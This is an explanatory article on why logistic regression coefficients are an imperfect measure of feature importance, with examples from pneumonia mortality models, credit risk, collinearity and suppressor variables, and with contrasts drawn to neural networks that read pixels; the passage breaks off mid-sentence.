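# Logistic regression coefficients as feature importance, and why this fails for models that read raw pixels

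## What a logistic regression coefficient says

Logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient will die or a borrower will default, from numbers that describe the case, called features. It multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, its coefficient, and adds up the results. Because anyone can look up the coefficients, people often treat them as an explanation of the model. They assume that a feature with a large coefficient matters a lot and one with a coefficient near zero hardly matters.

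In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) note that logistic regression coefficients "are often interpreted as the importance of each feature". They argue that this is difficult to do for most machine-learning models, because the models take in features such as pixel values, which match no concept a person would easily recognise, and the numbers inside a model can be just as hard to read. They propose measuring the importance of concepts instead, using a "concept activation vector", a direction among those internal numbers that they find from examples of a concept such as stripes. Interpreting coefficients as importance comes from much simpler models, where it has a precise meaning.

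### The formula and the odds

A logistic regression with features x1, x2 and so on computes the probability p of the outcome as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 + ...)))

Here b1 and b2 are the coefficients, b0 is a constant called the intercept, and exp is the exponential function. The sum in the inner brackets can be any number, and the function around it maps that number to a value between 0 and 1.

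To see what the sum stands for, one needs the odds of an event, which are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, or p/(1−p). UCLA's *How do I interpret odds ratios in logistic regression*, a tutorial for users of statistics software, gives the example of a probability of 0.8, for which the odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4, or "4 to 1". The natural logarithm of the odds is the log-odds. It is zero at a fifty-fifty chance, negative below that and positive above. Rearranging the formula gives

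log(p/(1−p)) = b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 + ...

so on the log-odds scale a logistic regression is plain addition.

Suppose a hospital estimates a pneumonia patient's risk of death from whether the patient lives in a nursing home and whether the patient is breathing fast, each coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. The intercept is −3, and the coefficients are 0.9 for living in a nursing home and 1.2 for fast breathing. These numbers are invented.

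| Patient | Log-odds | Odds | Probability of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3.0 | 0.0498 | 4.7% |
| Nursing home only | −2.1 | 0.1225 | 10.9% |
| Fast breathing only | −1.8 | 0.1653 | 14.2% |
| Both | −0.9 | 0.4066 | 28.9% |

Living in a nursing home adds about 6 percentage points to the risk of a patient who breathes normally, and almost 15 points to the risk of one who breathes fast. Its effect on the probability therefore varies between patients, but the odds grow by the same factor in both cases. This factor, exp(0.9) = 2.46, is called the odds ratio. In *Logistic Regression*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, Christoph Molnar derives the ratio by dividing the odds after a one-unit change in a feature by the odds before it. Every term cancels except the coefficient of the feature that changed.

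With an odds ratio of 2.46, the risk is less than 2.46 times as high. In the table it rises by a factor of 2.3 for patients who breathe normally and just over 2 for the others.

The coefficient of a numerical feature applies to each one-unit increase. UCLA's tutorial uses data on 200 students, 49 of them in an honors class, to predict who is in the class from their math scores. The coefficient is 0.156, so each extra point multiplies the odds of being in the class by 1.17, wherever the student is on the scale. The intercept gives the log odds when every feature is zero, even if no such case exists. For example, Molnar predicts the sex of penguins from body measurements, and the intercept of 95.86 applies to a penguin with a bill and flippers of zero length.

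Maximum likelihood estimation finds the coefficients from past cases with known outcomes. The resulting coefficients are the values under which the model assigns those outcomes the highest probability.

All of these readings assume that the other features stay the same, so a coefficient depends on which other features are in the model. When UCLA's model includes only the student's sex, the odds ratio for female students is 1.81, which matches the raw counts (32 to 77 among the women, 17 to 74 among the men). When mathematics and reading scores are added, it rises to 2.66. Both figures are correct, but the 2.66 compares women with men who have the same scores. Lipton (2016) warns in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that even the sign can change. Vaccination may be associated with a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or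 weak immunity. A coefficient also doesn't establish a cause, since an unrecorded factor may affect both the feature and the outcome.

### Three quantities called importance

"How important is this feature?" can mean at least three things, and people answer it with three different numbers.

One measure of a feature's importance is its raw coefficient, but this depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose a model includes body weight in kilograms, with a coefficient of 0.02. If the hospital switches to grams, the coefficient drops to 0.00002. A reader who ranks features by coefficient will conclude that weight now barely matters, even though every patient's predicted risk is unchanged. Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, makes the same point about height, whose coefficient is much larger when height is measured in metres rather than centimetres.

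The usual fix is to multiply the coefficient by the feature's standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical case lies from the average). If patients' weights have a standard deviation of 15 kilograms, the product is 0.02 × 15 = 0.3. In grams, it is 0.00002 × 15,000, also 0.3. Statisticians call this product a standardised coefficient, or beta coefficient. *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation* (Nohara, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2021) describes its absolute value as the measure of a feature's importance in models of this family.

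Ranking features by raw coefficient can give a different order from ranking them by coefficient multiplied by the feature's standard deviation. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, part of the manual for the scikit-learn software library, shows this with a linear model of wages based on a 1985 survey of 534 American workers. Union membership has the largest raw coefficient in absolute value, 0.117, compared with 0.035 for a year of experience. But union membership is a yes-or-no feature, while experience in the survey runs from 0 to 55 years. After multiplication by the standard deviation, age, experience and education rank highest, although the weights for age and experience are unreliable because the two rise together (collinearity).

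The third number is the coefficient multiplied by one person's value for the feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) reports that people who build linear models regularly inspect these products to find out why a prediction went wrong. Nohara and colleagues subtract the average first, so a feature's contribution is the coefficient times the difference between the patient's value and the mean. This makes sense for a feature like weight, which is never zero. With a coefficient of 0.02 and an average weight of 70 kilograms, the contribution of body weight for an 80-kilogram patient is 0.02 × (80 − 70) = 0.2.

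The three measures can disagree about the same model. Suppose the invented hospital also records a rare immune disorder, which has a coefficient of 2.0 and affects one patient in a hundred, and that one patient in five lives in a nursing home. The disorder's coefficient is more than twice the nursing home's. Multiplying each coefficient by its feature's spread reverses the order, giving 0.20 for the disorder and 0.36 for the nursing home, because the disorder is so rare that it explains little of the variation among patients. Yet for a patient who has it, the disorder adds 1.98 to the log-odds, compared with the average patient, and outweighs everything else on the chart.

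The standardised coefficient is a global measure of a feature's importance because it describes the model over a whole population, while the feature's contribution for one patient is a local measure. The two are easy to confuse because both come as a list of features with a number beside each.

Grömping sides with critics of the standardised coefficient as a global measure, who find that the scaling introduces something artificial, and cites Achen's earlier argument that the raw coefficient is the proper measure of theoretical importance wherever a feature has a natural scale. Achen also proposed multiplying the coefficient by the feature's average to measure how much the feature contributes to the general level of the outcome. After reviewing these and many more elaborate measures, Grömping concludes that none has a convincing theoretical basis, though some are useful for a rough assessment.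 So analysts have to define "importance" before they can compute it, even with a dozen well-understood features.

### Pixels, units and gradients

A black-and-white digital photograph is a grid of small squares called pixels, and the file stores the brightness of each pixel as a number, commonly from 0 for black to 255 for white. Reading the grid row by row turns it into a list of features. An image of 100 by 100 pixels gives 10,000 features, or 30,000 if it is in colour, because each pixel then needs a value for red, green and blue.

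A logistic regression can take that list as input, and it will have 10,000 coefficients. But each feature is now the brightness at one position in the image. Feature 4,217, for example, is the brightness at row 43, column 17, which falls on a cat's ear in one photograph and on the curtain behind the cat in the next.

Most systems that recognise images use a neural network instead. A network is made of many small units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. This is very nearly a logistic regression, and lecture slides from Stanford describe deep learning as "many logistic regression pieces stacked on top of each other". In many networks, the fixed function replaces negative sums with zero and leaves other sums unchanged. The function's output is the unit's activation for that image.

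Units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes in the pixels, and each later layer takes in the activations of the one before it. The last layer produces a score for each possible label, such as "zebra" or "taxi". A network with many layers is called deep. The activations at any layer form a list of numbers, as the pixels do. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the correct labels for the training images get higher scores.

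After training, those weights are as fixed as the coefficients of a logistic regression, but they belong to the connections between units, and no single weight gives the effect of a pixel on the final score. A toy network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and one unit shows this. The unit computes x1 − x2, replacing a negative result with zero, and the score is twice the unit's activation. At x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.3, the score is 1.0, and raising x1 by 0.01 raises it by 0.02. At x1 = 0.2 and x2 = 0.3, the difference is negative, so the score is zero and raising x1 by 0.01 doesn't change it. The coefficient of x1 would therefore have to be 2 in the first case and 0 in the second, even though the network's weights are the same.

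The gradient lists these rates, one for each feature, at a given input. In the toy network it is (2, −2) at the first point and (0, 0) at the second. In a logistic regression, the gradient of the log-odds is the list of coefficients, and it is the same for every patient. For this reason, Sundararajan and colleagues call the gradient a natural analogue of the coefficients for a deep network. For an image classifier, the gradient at a particular photograph gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the score for "zebra" would change if that pixel became slightly brighter.

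### What the reading requires

Two things have to be true before a list of features and weights can explain a model in the way that people hope.

A coefficient can be interpreted only if its feature means something by itself. Lipton calls this decomposability, the property that every input, parameter and calculation in a model has an intuitive explanation, and observes that it rules out models whose features are anonymous or heavily engineered. A doctor can check the weight on "lives in a nursing home" against experience, but can't do the same for the weight on the brightness at row 43, column 17, even if that weight is perfectly accurate.

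Each feature also needs one weight that holds for every input. An ordinary logistic regression has this property by construction, but adding an interaction term, a feature made by multiplying two others, removes it. UCLA adds one to its model of honors students by multiplying sex by mathematics score. An extra point in mathematics then multiplies the odds by 1.14 for men and 1.22 for women. In a sample this small, the gap between the two could easily be chance, but the coefficients change meaning either way. The coefficient for being female was 0.59 when sex was the only feature, and is −2.90 in the new model. It is now the difference in log odds between women and men who score zero in mathematics, though no student in the data scored below 30. At a score of 50, the model still gives women the better odds. With one interaction, a reader can still write out two lists of weights, one for each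 sex, but in a deep network the list can change from one photograph to the next.

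## Predicting pneumonia deaths from 46 clinical facts

Hospital records come closer than photographs to meeting both conditions, because most of the numbers in them are facts a doctor can name. In the mid-1990s, researchers on a University of Pittsburgh project used such records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. They hoped to identify patients at such low risk that doctors could safely treat them at home, which is cheaper and usually more comfortable.

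*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models on the records of 14,199 adults who were patients at 78 American hospitals in the late 1980s. About 11% of them died. Doctors on the project selected 46 facts about each patient, including age, heart rate, laboratory results and any history of asthma, diabetes or cancer. The team trained the models on 9,847 cases and tested them on the other 4,352.

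The logistic regression in this comparison used 20 of the 46 features, plus nine interaction terms. The neural network used all 46 and had about 600 weights. Cooper and colleagues considered neural networks effective, but warned that it is hard to see what a trained network has learned, or to build in medical knowledge that the data lack.

Researchers often measure the accuracy of such models by the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. A model that ranks every pair correctly has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The AUC depends only on the ranking, so halving every predicted risk would leave it unchanged.

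*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), a later account of the project, reports that neural networks were the project's most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. For the 14,199 patients, the gap was only about 0.02.

The larger gap probably makes logistic regression look worse than it was. It comes from *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), in which Cooper, Abraham and colleagues used a separate set of 2,287 patients and predicted severe complications and some admissions to intensive care as well as deaths. Their logistic regression scored 0.774 after training on 1,601 cases, but 0.829 after training on only 800 of them. They suggest that their feature selection method may have caused the drop. A set of if-then rules scored 0.851, not significantly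 worse than the best network's 0.863, so a hospital that insisted on a readable model would have lost little accuracy.

### The asthma rule

The if-then rules came from a program that searches the data for combinations of facts that predict the outcome. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of a rule that predicts high risk if a patient's systolic blood pressure is below 60. On one of the pneumonia datasets, the program produced an unexpected rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

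Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the team took the rule to the doctors at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals treat them as high-risk patients and often send them straight to intensive care. This care was apparently so effective that fewer of them died. This explanation was the doctors' judgement of what had probably happened rather than the result of a test.

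The pattern was dangerous because the team wanted to use the predictions to decide whom to admit. All 14,199 patients had been in hospital, so Cooper and colleagues had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. This assumption fails for patients with asthma, whose risk was low because of the hospital care. Doctors who followed a model that rated these patients as low-risk would have withheld that care.

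The sign of a coefficient can depend on treatment. Suppose that 11% of pneumonia patients without asthma die under ordinary care. Under the same care, 22% of patients with asthma would die, but they all receive intensive care and only 8% die. A logistic regression with asthma as its only feature gives an odds ratio of (0.08/0.92)/(0.11/0.89) = 0.70, or a coefficient of −0.35. If everyone had received ordinary care, the odds ratio would have been 2.28 and the coefficient +0.83.

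Both coefficients are calculated correctly. The first compares patients as doctors actually treated them, which is all a coefficient from hospital records can do. A causal effect is the difference an action would make to the same patients. To decide whether to admit people with asthma, a doctor needs to know the effect of hospital care on them, which can't be estimated from records that include no patients treated at home.

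*From algorithms to action* (2024) notes that medical prediction models in general estimate the chance of an outcome on the assumption that doctors will keep making the same treatment decisions. This assumption is right for some purposes. Caruana gives the example of an insurance company estimating how much money to set aside. Its forecasts will be more accurate if the model gives patients with asthma a lower risk of death, because these patients will continue to get the same care.

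If a hospital used the model for admissions, however, the care would change and the prediction would stop being true, as Lipton observes. The hospital might notice that patients the model had rated low-risk were dying, but other harmful models would be harder to catch. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) proves that after a hospital adopts a model, it can make outcomes worse for a group of patients and still separate high-risk from low-risk patients well. For example, if a model predicts that certain patients will die and doctors therefore treat them less, more of them will die and the model will look accurate.

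Asthma has a negative sign in other data too. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, a meta-analysis of COVID-19 patients in Spain, found an odds ratio of 0.78 for death. It states that asthma "reduced the risk of death by 22%", but the odds were 22% lower, not the risk, and an association doesn't show that asthma caused the difference.

A single yes-or-no feature for asthma may also be too coarse, because the model has to give patients with stable asthma and patients having an acute attack the same coefficient. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* looked at people with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Compared with patients without asthma, those with stable asthma had lower odds of dying in intensive care (odds ratio 0.57), while those having an acute attack had much higher odds (4.01, with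 a wide margin of error).

### Changing the weight

The project's logistic regression had learned the same pattern as the rules. Its asthma coefficient was negative, but anyone could find it in the list of coefficients and replace it with zero or a positive number.

The coefficient showed only how the model would treat a patient with asthma. Nothing in the list of coefficients marked the negative sign as an error, and neither did the model's accuracy on the test cases, since those patients had received the same special care. Doctors had to spot the problem and supply the corrected weight. Setting the weight to zero means treating asthma as if it makes no difference, and someone has to choose the size of a positive weight. Caruana described this limit in a 2024 interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal. If a hospital gives aspirin to every patient with a certain heart condition, its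 records can never show how those patients would have fared without it.

Caruana recommends keeping the asthma feature during training and editing its weight afterwards. He warns that deleting the column and retraining the model doesn't solve the problem. The 46 features also include wheezing and chronic lung disease, which are common among people with asthma, so a retrained model can shift some of the negative weight to them.

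The neural network had no single weight for asthma that the team could edit. They assumed that if the rule program had found the pattern, the network had too. They could have repaired this in several ways, such as by retraining the network without the asthma patients or recording all of those patients as deaths. But they had learned about the asthma problem only because another method printed a readable rule, and they couldn't tell what other patterns the network had learned. Caruana and colleagues imagine that pregnant women with pneumonia also get especially intensive care. The network might then have rated them as low-risk and recommended against admitting them, and no one would have known to check for this. The team chose logistic regression instead of using the network on patients.

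### Curves in place of coefficients

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 patients with a different kind of model, which keeps the addition of a logistic regression but drops its straight lines. A generalised additive model replaces the product b1x1 with a function f1(x1), which can take almost any shape, so an extra year of age can add more to the log-odds at 80 than at 30:

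log(p/(1−p)) = b0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ...

Each function can be drawn as a curve, with the feature on the horizontal axis and its contribution to the log-odds on the vertical axis. A doctor can see what age adds to a patient's risk by reading the height of the age curve at the patient's age. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

The model can also include terms for pairs of features, such as f12(x1, x2), which a reader can view as a coloured map. Caruana and colleagues used ten of the 1,035 possible pairs of the 46 features. In one of these terms, cancer adds the most risk for the youngest adults, perhaps because many young adults with cancer have had it since childhood.

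On the test cases, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.8432. The additive model scored 0.8542, and adding the ten pairs raised this to 0.8576. Two methods that combine many decision trees, and are much harder to interpret, scored slightly lower than either additive model, at 0.8460 and 0.8493. Much of the gain over logistic regression seems to come from the shape of the curves. For logistic regression, doctors had divided age and other measurements into bands, such as 40 to 54 years. When the additive model with pairs was given the same bands, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

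The curve for age is flat at about −0.27 up to 50. It reaches zero at around 70, climbs to +0.35 at 86 and then levels off, with small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may be related to retirement and the second to how doctors treat very old patients, but they don't know whether either is real. They warn that the curves, like coefficients, describe correlations and depend on which other features are in the model.

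The asthma term was negative again. A history of chest pain and chronic lung disease also lowered the predicted risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since these patients may also get earlier and more intensive care. The 1990s project had missed both patterns. Caruana believes the neural network had picked up the chest-pain pattern too, which would mean the team had been right to worry about what else the network had learned.

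Other curves exposed a problem with the data. Heart rate was zero for 91% of patients, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120 beats per minute. Cooper and colleagues had explained in a note to their 1997 table that the database enters a zero when a measurement is normal or missing. A single coefficient for beats per minute would have treated these zeros as real heart rates. Dividing the rates into bands avoids this by putting all the zeros in the normal band. The heart rate curve still couldn't show which zeros were normal rates and which were missing measurements.

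### Two tests of a readable model

Decomposability requires every part of a model to make sense. Lipton also describes a stricter test, simulatability, which a model passes if a person can take a patient's data and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.

The scoring system built from the same hospital records passes this test easily. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997) sorts patients into five classes by their risk of death within 30 days. It is based on a logistic regression but uses points that a doctor can add up on paper. According to FPnotebook, a medical reference site, a patient gets one point for each year of age, 10 for living in a nursing home, 30 for cancer and 20 for breathing more than 30 times a minute, but none for asthma. A 70-year-old man who lives in a nursing home, has cancer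 and breathes that fast has 70 + 10 + 30 + 20 = 130 points.

Each rule is easy to understand, but the rule sets in the 1997 comparison averaged 204 rules, and the largest had 427. When rules that applied to a patient disagreed, the program weighed them against each other. A doctor could spot a bad rule in such a list, but could hardly work out a patient's prediction by hand. The rule sets were decomposable but not simulatable, and decomposability was enough to find the asthma problem.

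Lipton therefore objects to the common claim that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not, because a linear model with many features can be harder to follow than a compact network. The logistic regression in the 2005 comparison had 102 features. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Nobody can study a graph for every term, so they list the terms that contribute most to one patient's risk. For a patient with a 93% chance of returning, the largest contributions came from 40 hospital stays in total (0.31) and 19 in the past year (0.30). This is a local explanation, which covers only one patient, so a dangerous pattern that affects other patients could go unnoticed among the remaining terms.

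Linear models can also fail the test of decomposability because, Lipton argues, they often need heavily processed features to match a deep network's accuracy. Deep networks usually take raw data, which Lipton counts in their favour because the inputs at least make intuitive sense. This argument works for blood pressure readings but is much weaker for pixels.

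## Credit risk, and how coefficients on named features mislead

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives rejected loan applicants a right to know the reasons. Logistic regression seems well suited to supplying them, because its features are facts such as income, debts and missed payments, and each feature has one weight that applies to every applicant.

Readers can still misinterpret the coefficients. They may misjudge how much a coefficient changes a probability, or compare the weights of two features so strongly correlated that their effects are hard to separate. They may also assume that a feature with a large weight must carry information about who repays.

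### The same coefficient, different changes in risk

A logistic regression coefficient is a change in log-odds, but lenders and borrowers usually think in probabilities. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with two people. A model puts Alice's risk at 10% and Bob's at 25%, and anyone at 50% or more counts as high-risk. Both ask how their risk will change if a feature rises by one unit, and both are told that its coefficient is 1.61.

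The exponential of 1.61 is 5, so the odds become five times as large. Alice's odds rise from 0.1/0.9 = 0.111 to 0.556, which is a probability of 0.556/1.556, or about 36%. Bob's risk rises to about 63%, so only Bob becomes high-risk.

| Risk before | Odds before | Odds after | Risk after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (Alice) | 0.111 | 0.556 | 36% | 26 points |
| 25% (Bob) | 0.333 | 1.667 | 63% | 38 points |
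| 90% | 9 | 45 | 98% | 8 points |

For a small change in a feature, the predicted probability p changes by roughly the coefficient times p(1−p) per unit. The factor p(1−p) is 0.09 at a risk of 10% and peaks at 0.25 at a risk of 50%.

Dervovic and colleagues tested whether specialists can work out such changes. They sent a questionnaire to 101 AI researchers and practitioners at their own bank, JP Morgan, and analysed the answers of 36 who had completed the practice questions and enough of the rest. Each of the six scenarios showed two small models with their intercepts and coefficients, the values of two features, and each model's output. One feature then changed by a stated amount. Participants had to say whether each output would rise or fall, and choose the approximate size of the change from 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or "don't know".

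Each pair consisted of a logistic regression and a linearised version of it, whose coefficients directly give changes in probability. Participants were slightly better at judging the direction of the change with the linearised model, by 3 to 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval). This small gap is unsurprising, because the sign of the coefficient gives the direction in both models. The gap was 23 to 50 points for judging the size of the change. The most common answer for the logistic model was "don't know", followed by wrong answers, while most answers for the linearised model were right.

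The participants didn't know what kind of models they were looking at, so they had to infer each model's behaviour from three practice scenarios. A rule that multiplies and adds is much easier to guess than the logistic formula. The study therefore shows that even specialists can't tell from coefficients alone how far a prediction will move, though they might be able to work it out if they knew the formula and had a calculator.

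To linearise a trained logistic regression, Dervovic and colleagues replace its S-shaped curve with the straight line that fits it best, cut off at 0 and 1:

probability = 1/2 + (log-odds)/5.2

The coefficient of 1.61 becomes 1.61/5.2 = 0.31, so one more unit adds 31 percentage points to the risk for both Alice and Bob. Their starting risks also shift slightly, to 8% and 29%, and the extra unit raises them to about 39% and 60%. Across 24 credit and bankruptcy datasets, linearising three types of model lowered the AUC by at most 0.003, according to the researchers' overall estimates.

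The drawback is that any risk below about 7% becomes 0, and any risk above about 93% becomes 1. This happened to about 80% of the predictions of two of the linearised models on loans from the company Lending Club. A lender who charges different interest rates for a 1% risk and a 6% risk couldn't use such a model.

Even without the S-shaped curve, visible coefficients may not help people as much as expected. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) used ordinary linear regressions, whose coefficients were in dollars. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some used a model with two features and others one with eight, and only some could see the coefficients. The two models made the same predictions for almost every apartment.

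In the first experiment, people who saw a two-feature model with its coefficients were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model without coefficients. Following the model more closely would have helped them on typical apartments, where it was more accurate than they were.

Seeing the coefficients also made people worse at correcting a bad prediction. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom, so they priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms too high. People who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the models' price than people who didn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload, and in a later experiment the difference nearly disappeared when a note pointed out the odd layout. Unlike the doctors who questioned the asthma rule while examining the model itself, these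 participants were judging one apartment at a time.

### Features that rise and fall together

In both studies, the coefficients were at least well defined. When features are strongly correlated, the data may barely determine their coefficients. Such features are common in lending. One public dataset of credit card customers in Taiwan includes each customer's bills for six consecutive months, and some of these bills have a correlation of 0.95 with each other. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) notes that modellers tend to include many predictors, so some are likely to be correlated.

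The extreme case is two identical features. Suppose a lender records income twice, once from the application form and once from the employer, and the figures always agree. If x is the income, the log-odds of default are

b0 + b1x + b2x = b0 + (b1 + b2)x

Only the sum of the two coefficients affects the predictions. If the best sum is −0.8, then the pairs −0.8 and 0, −0.4 and −0.4, and −3.0 and 2.2 all fit the data equally well. With the last pair, someone reading the coefficients would conclude that the employer's figure affects the prediction in the opposite direction from the applicant's.

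Many programs choose a split by adding a penalty for large coefficients. A ridge penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients, and a lasso penalty to the sum of their absolute values. Both penalties also pull the total towards zero, but for a fixed total of −0.8 they affect the choice of split as follows.

| Coefficients | Sum of squares (ridge) | Sum of absolute values (lasso) |
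|---|---|---|
| −0.8 and 0 | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| −0.6 and −0.2 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| −0.4 and −0.4 | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| −3.0 and 2.2 | 13.84 | 5.2 |

When two features are identical, ridge splits the weight equally between them. Lasso rules out opposite signs, but its penalty is the same for every other split, so the result depends on the details of the algorithm. If the features differ slightly, lasso often keeps one and drops the other, and chance variation in the sample can decide which. A reader might then think the dropped feature is irrelevant. With ridge, a reader might think income matters half as much as it does, because its weight is split between two coefficients.

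The choice of penalty can therefore affect which relevant features an analyst finds. In an experiment on gene activity, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) used a method that explains predictions by following the fitted model closely. The method found more of the truly relevant features when the model was an elastic net than when it was a lasso. An elastic net combines the lasso and ridge penalties and spreads weight among correlated features.

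When two features are similar but not identical, the data determine how the weight is split between them, but only imprecisely. In an ordinary linear regression with two features whose correlation is r, the variance of each estimated coefficient is 1/(1−r²) times what it would be without the correlation. At r = 0.95 this factor is about 10, so the margin of error is about three times as wide. Predictions for typical borrowers are barely affected, because an error in one coefficient offsets the error in the other.

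For a borrower with an unusual combination of bills, such as a very high one followed by a very low one, the errors no longer cancel. The same problem affects explanations that change one correlated feature and hold the other fixed, because they run the model on cases unlike any in its training data. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* therefore suggests treating correlated predictors as a single feature when giving reasons for a refusal. The lender would report the combined effect of the recent bills, which the data determine fairly well, without dividing it among them.

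### Rankings that change from one model to the next

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no method of ranking features can fully overcome collinearity. They define three properties that people want from a ranking:

- It is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives that feature more importance.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
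- It is complete if it decides every pair of features, with no ties.

The proof assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, training can produce one model in which the first matters more and another in which the second does. This is called the Rashomon property. Suppose a ranking is complete, stable and faithful. Because it is complete, it must rank one of the two features above the other, say income above the debt ratio. Because it is stable, it must keep that order for every model. But because it is faithful, it must rank the debt ratio above income for the model in which the debt ratio matters more. This is a contradiction, so no ranking can have all three properties.

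Caraker and colleagues checked the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The core result assumes only the Rashomon property. The proof doesn't show whether a particular lender's data have that property, which has to be tested empirically.

To find out how common the problem is, they surveyed 77 public datasets. On each, they trained 20 models with XGBoost, a program that builds many decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The 20 models differed only in the random seed, the number that starts the program's random choices. The researchers ranked the features by SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the features by averaging what each one adds when the features enter in different orders. (For a linear model with independent features, this gives the coefficient times the distance from the average.)

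In 52 of the 77 datasets (68%), at least one pair of correlated features changed places in the ranking in more than 10% of the models. The same was true of 40 of the 43 datasets with 20 or more features. A dataset needs only one unstable pair to count, so datasets with many features have more chances to qualify, and the survey doesn't show that most of a typical ranking is unreliable.

A change at the top of the list can matter to a rejected applicant, though. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, including salary, bonus and overtime, and trained 25 models. For 43% of the 6,602 applicants who were denied, the main reason given would have depended on which model the lender used.

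The ranking of two correlated features becomes unstable only when they are also similar in importance. In a dataset of 32,581 Lending Club loans, a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important and their ranking was stable, as were the rankings of all the other correlated pairs.

The survey's results don't carry over directly to logistic regression. If no feature is a linear combination of the others, and the features don't separate the two outcomes perfectly, exactly one set of coefficients maximizes the likelihood, and a reliable algorithm will find it whatever the seed. Caraker and colleagues exempt deterministic training that yields a single model. Even XGBoost gave the same ranking for 50 different seeds once they turned off its random sampling of rows and columns.

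A logistic regression does vary with the sample. If a bank refits its model on next year's borrowers, two similar features may swap places in the ranking even though the relationship between income and default hasn't changed. Caraker and colleagues tested this kind of variation with XGBoost by fixing the seed and training each of 50 models on a different 80% of the rows. They found 45 unstable pairs, compared with 67 when the variation came from the program's own sampling. If "stable" means the same for every sample the bank might have drawn, the theorem can apply to logistic regression too. The standard errors that statistical software reports beside the coefficients partly indicate this instability, but a plain ranking omits them.

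Caraker and colleagues solve this by giving up completeness. They average the SHAP values of many models and report a tie when two features can't be separated. In the simulated loan applications, averaging over 25 models made every applicant's main reason stable, with a tie among the income features in 12% of cases. But the lender still decides with one model. The average describes what models trained this way tend to rely on, and the model that rejected the applicant may have relied on something else.

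### A large weight on a feature with no signal

A feature can also have a large, stable coefficient and say nothing about the outcome. Suppose a bank looks at the balance of an applicant's current account. The balance is higher for people who usually keep more savings, which predicts repayment, but also for people whose payday was recent, which doesn't. Let s be the usual savings and d the effect of payday. The bank records two features:

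x1 = s + d (the balance)

x2 = d (the payday effect)

For simplicity, let s and d be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the log-odds of repayment equal s. The bank can't observe s directly, but it can compute x1 − x2 = (s + d) − d = s. The best weights are therefore 1 on x1 and −1 on x2.

Knowing only x2 wouldn't help the bank at all. The model uses it to remove the payday effect from the balance, and without it, half of the variation in the balance would be noise. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Ranking the two features by the size of their weights makes them look equally important, and the negative sign on x2 wrongly suggests that people who have just been paid are worse borrowers.

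Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, use the same arithmetic to warn brain researchers. One sensor picks up a brain signal mixed with a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and another picks up only the disturbance. A classifier gives weight to both, so a surgeon who used large weights to locate a brain function might cut in the wrong place.

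A suppressor can even have a larger weight than the informative feature. In a second example, Haufe and colleagues simulate two conditions that differ only in the first sensor. This sensor has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition, and the second has a correlation of 0.04. The best linear classifier raises the correlation to 0.92 by giving the second sensor twice the weight of the first.

They propose computing an activation pattern, the covariance of each feature with the model's output. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and zero when they have no linear relationship. In the bank's case, the output is s. Its covariance with x1 is the variance of s, which is 1, and its covariance with x2 is 0. The activation pattern is therefore (1, 0), which assigns importance only to the balance.

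The pattern can also be computed from the weights. For a model with one output it is

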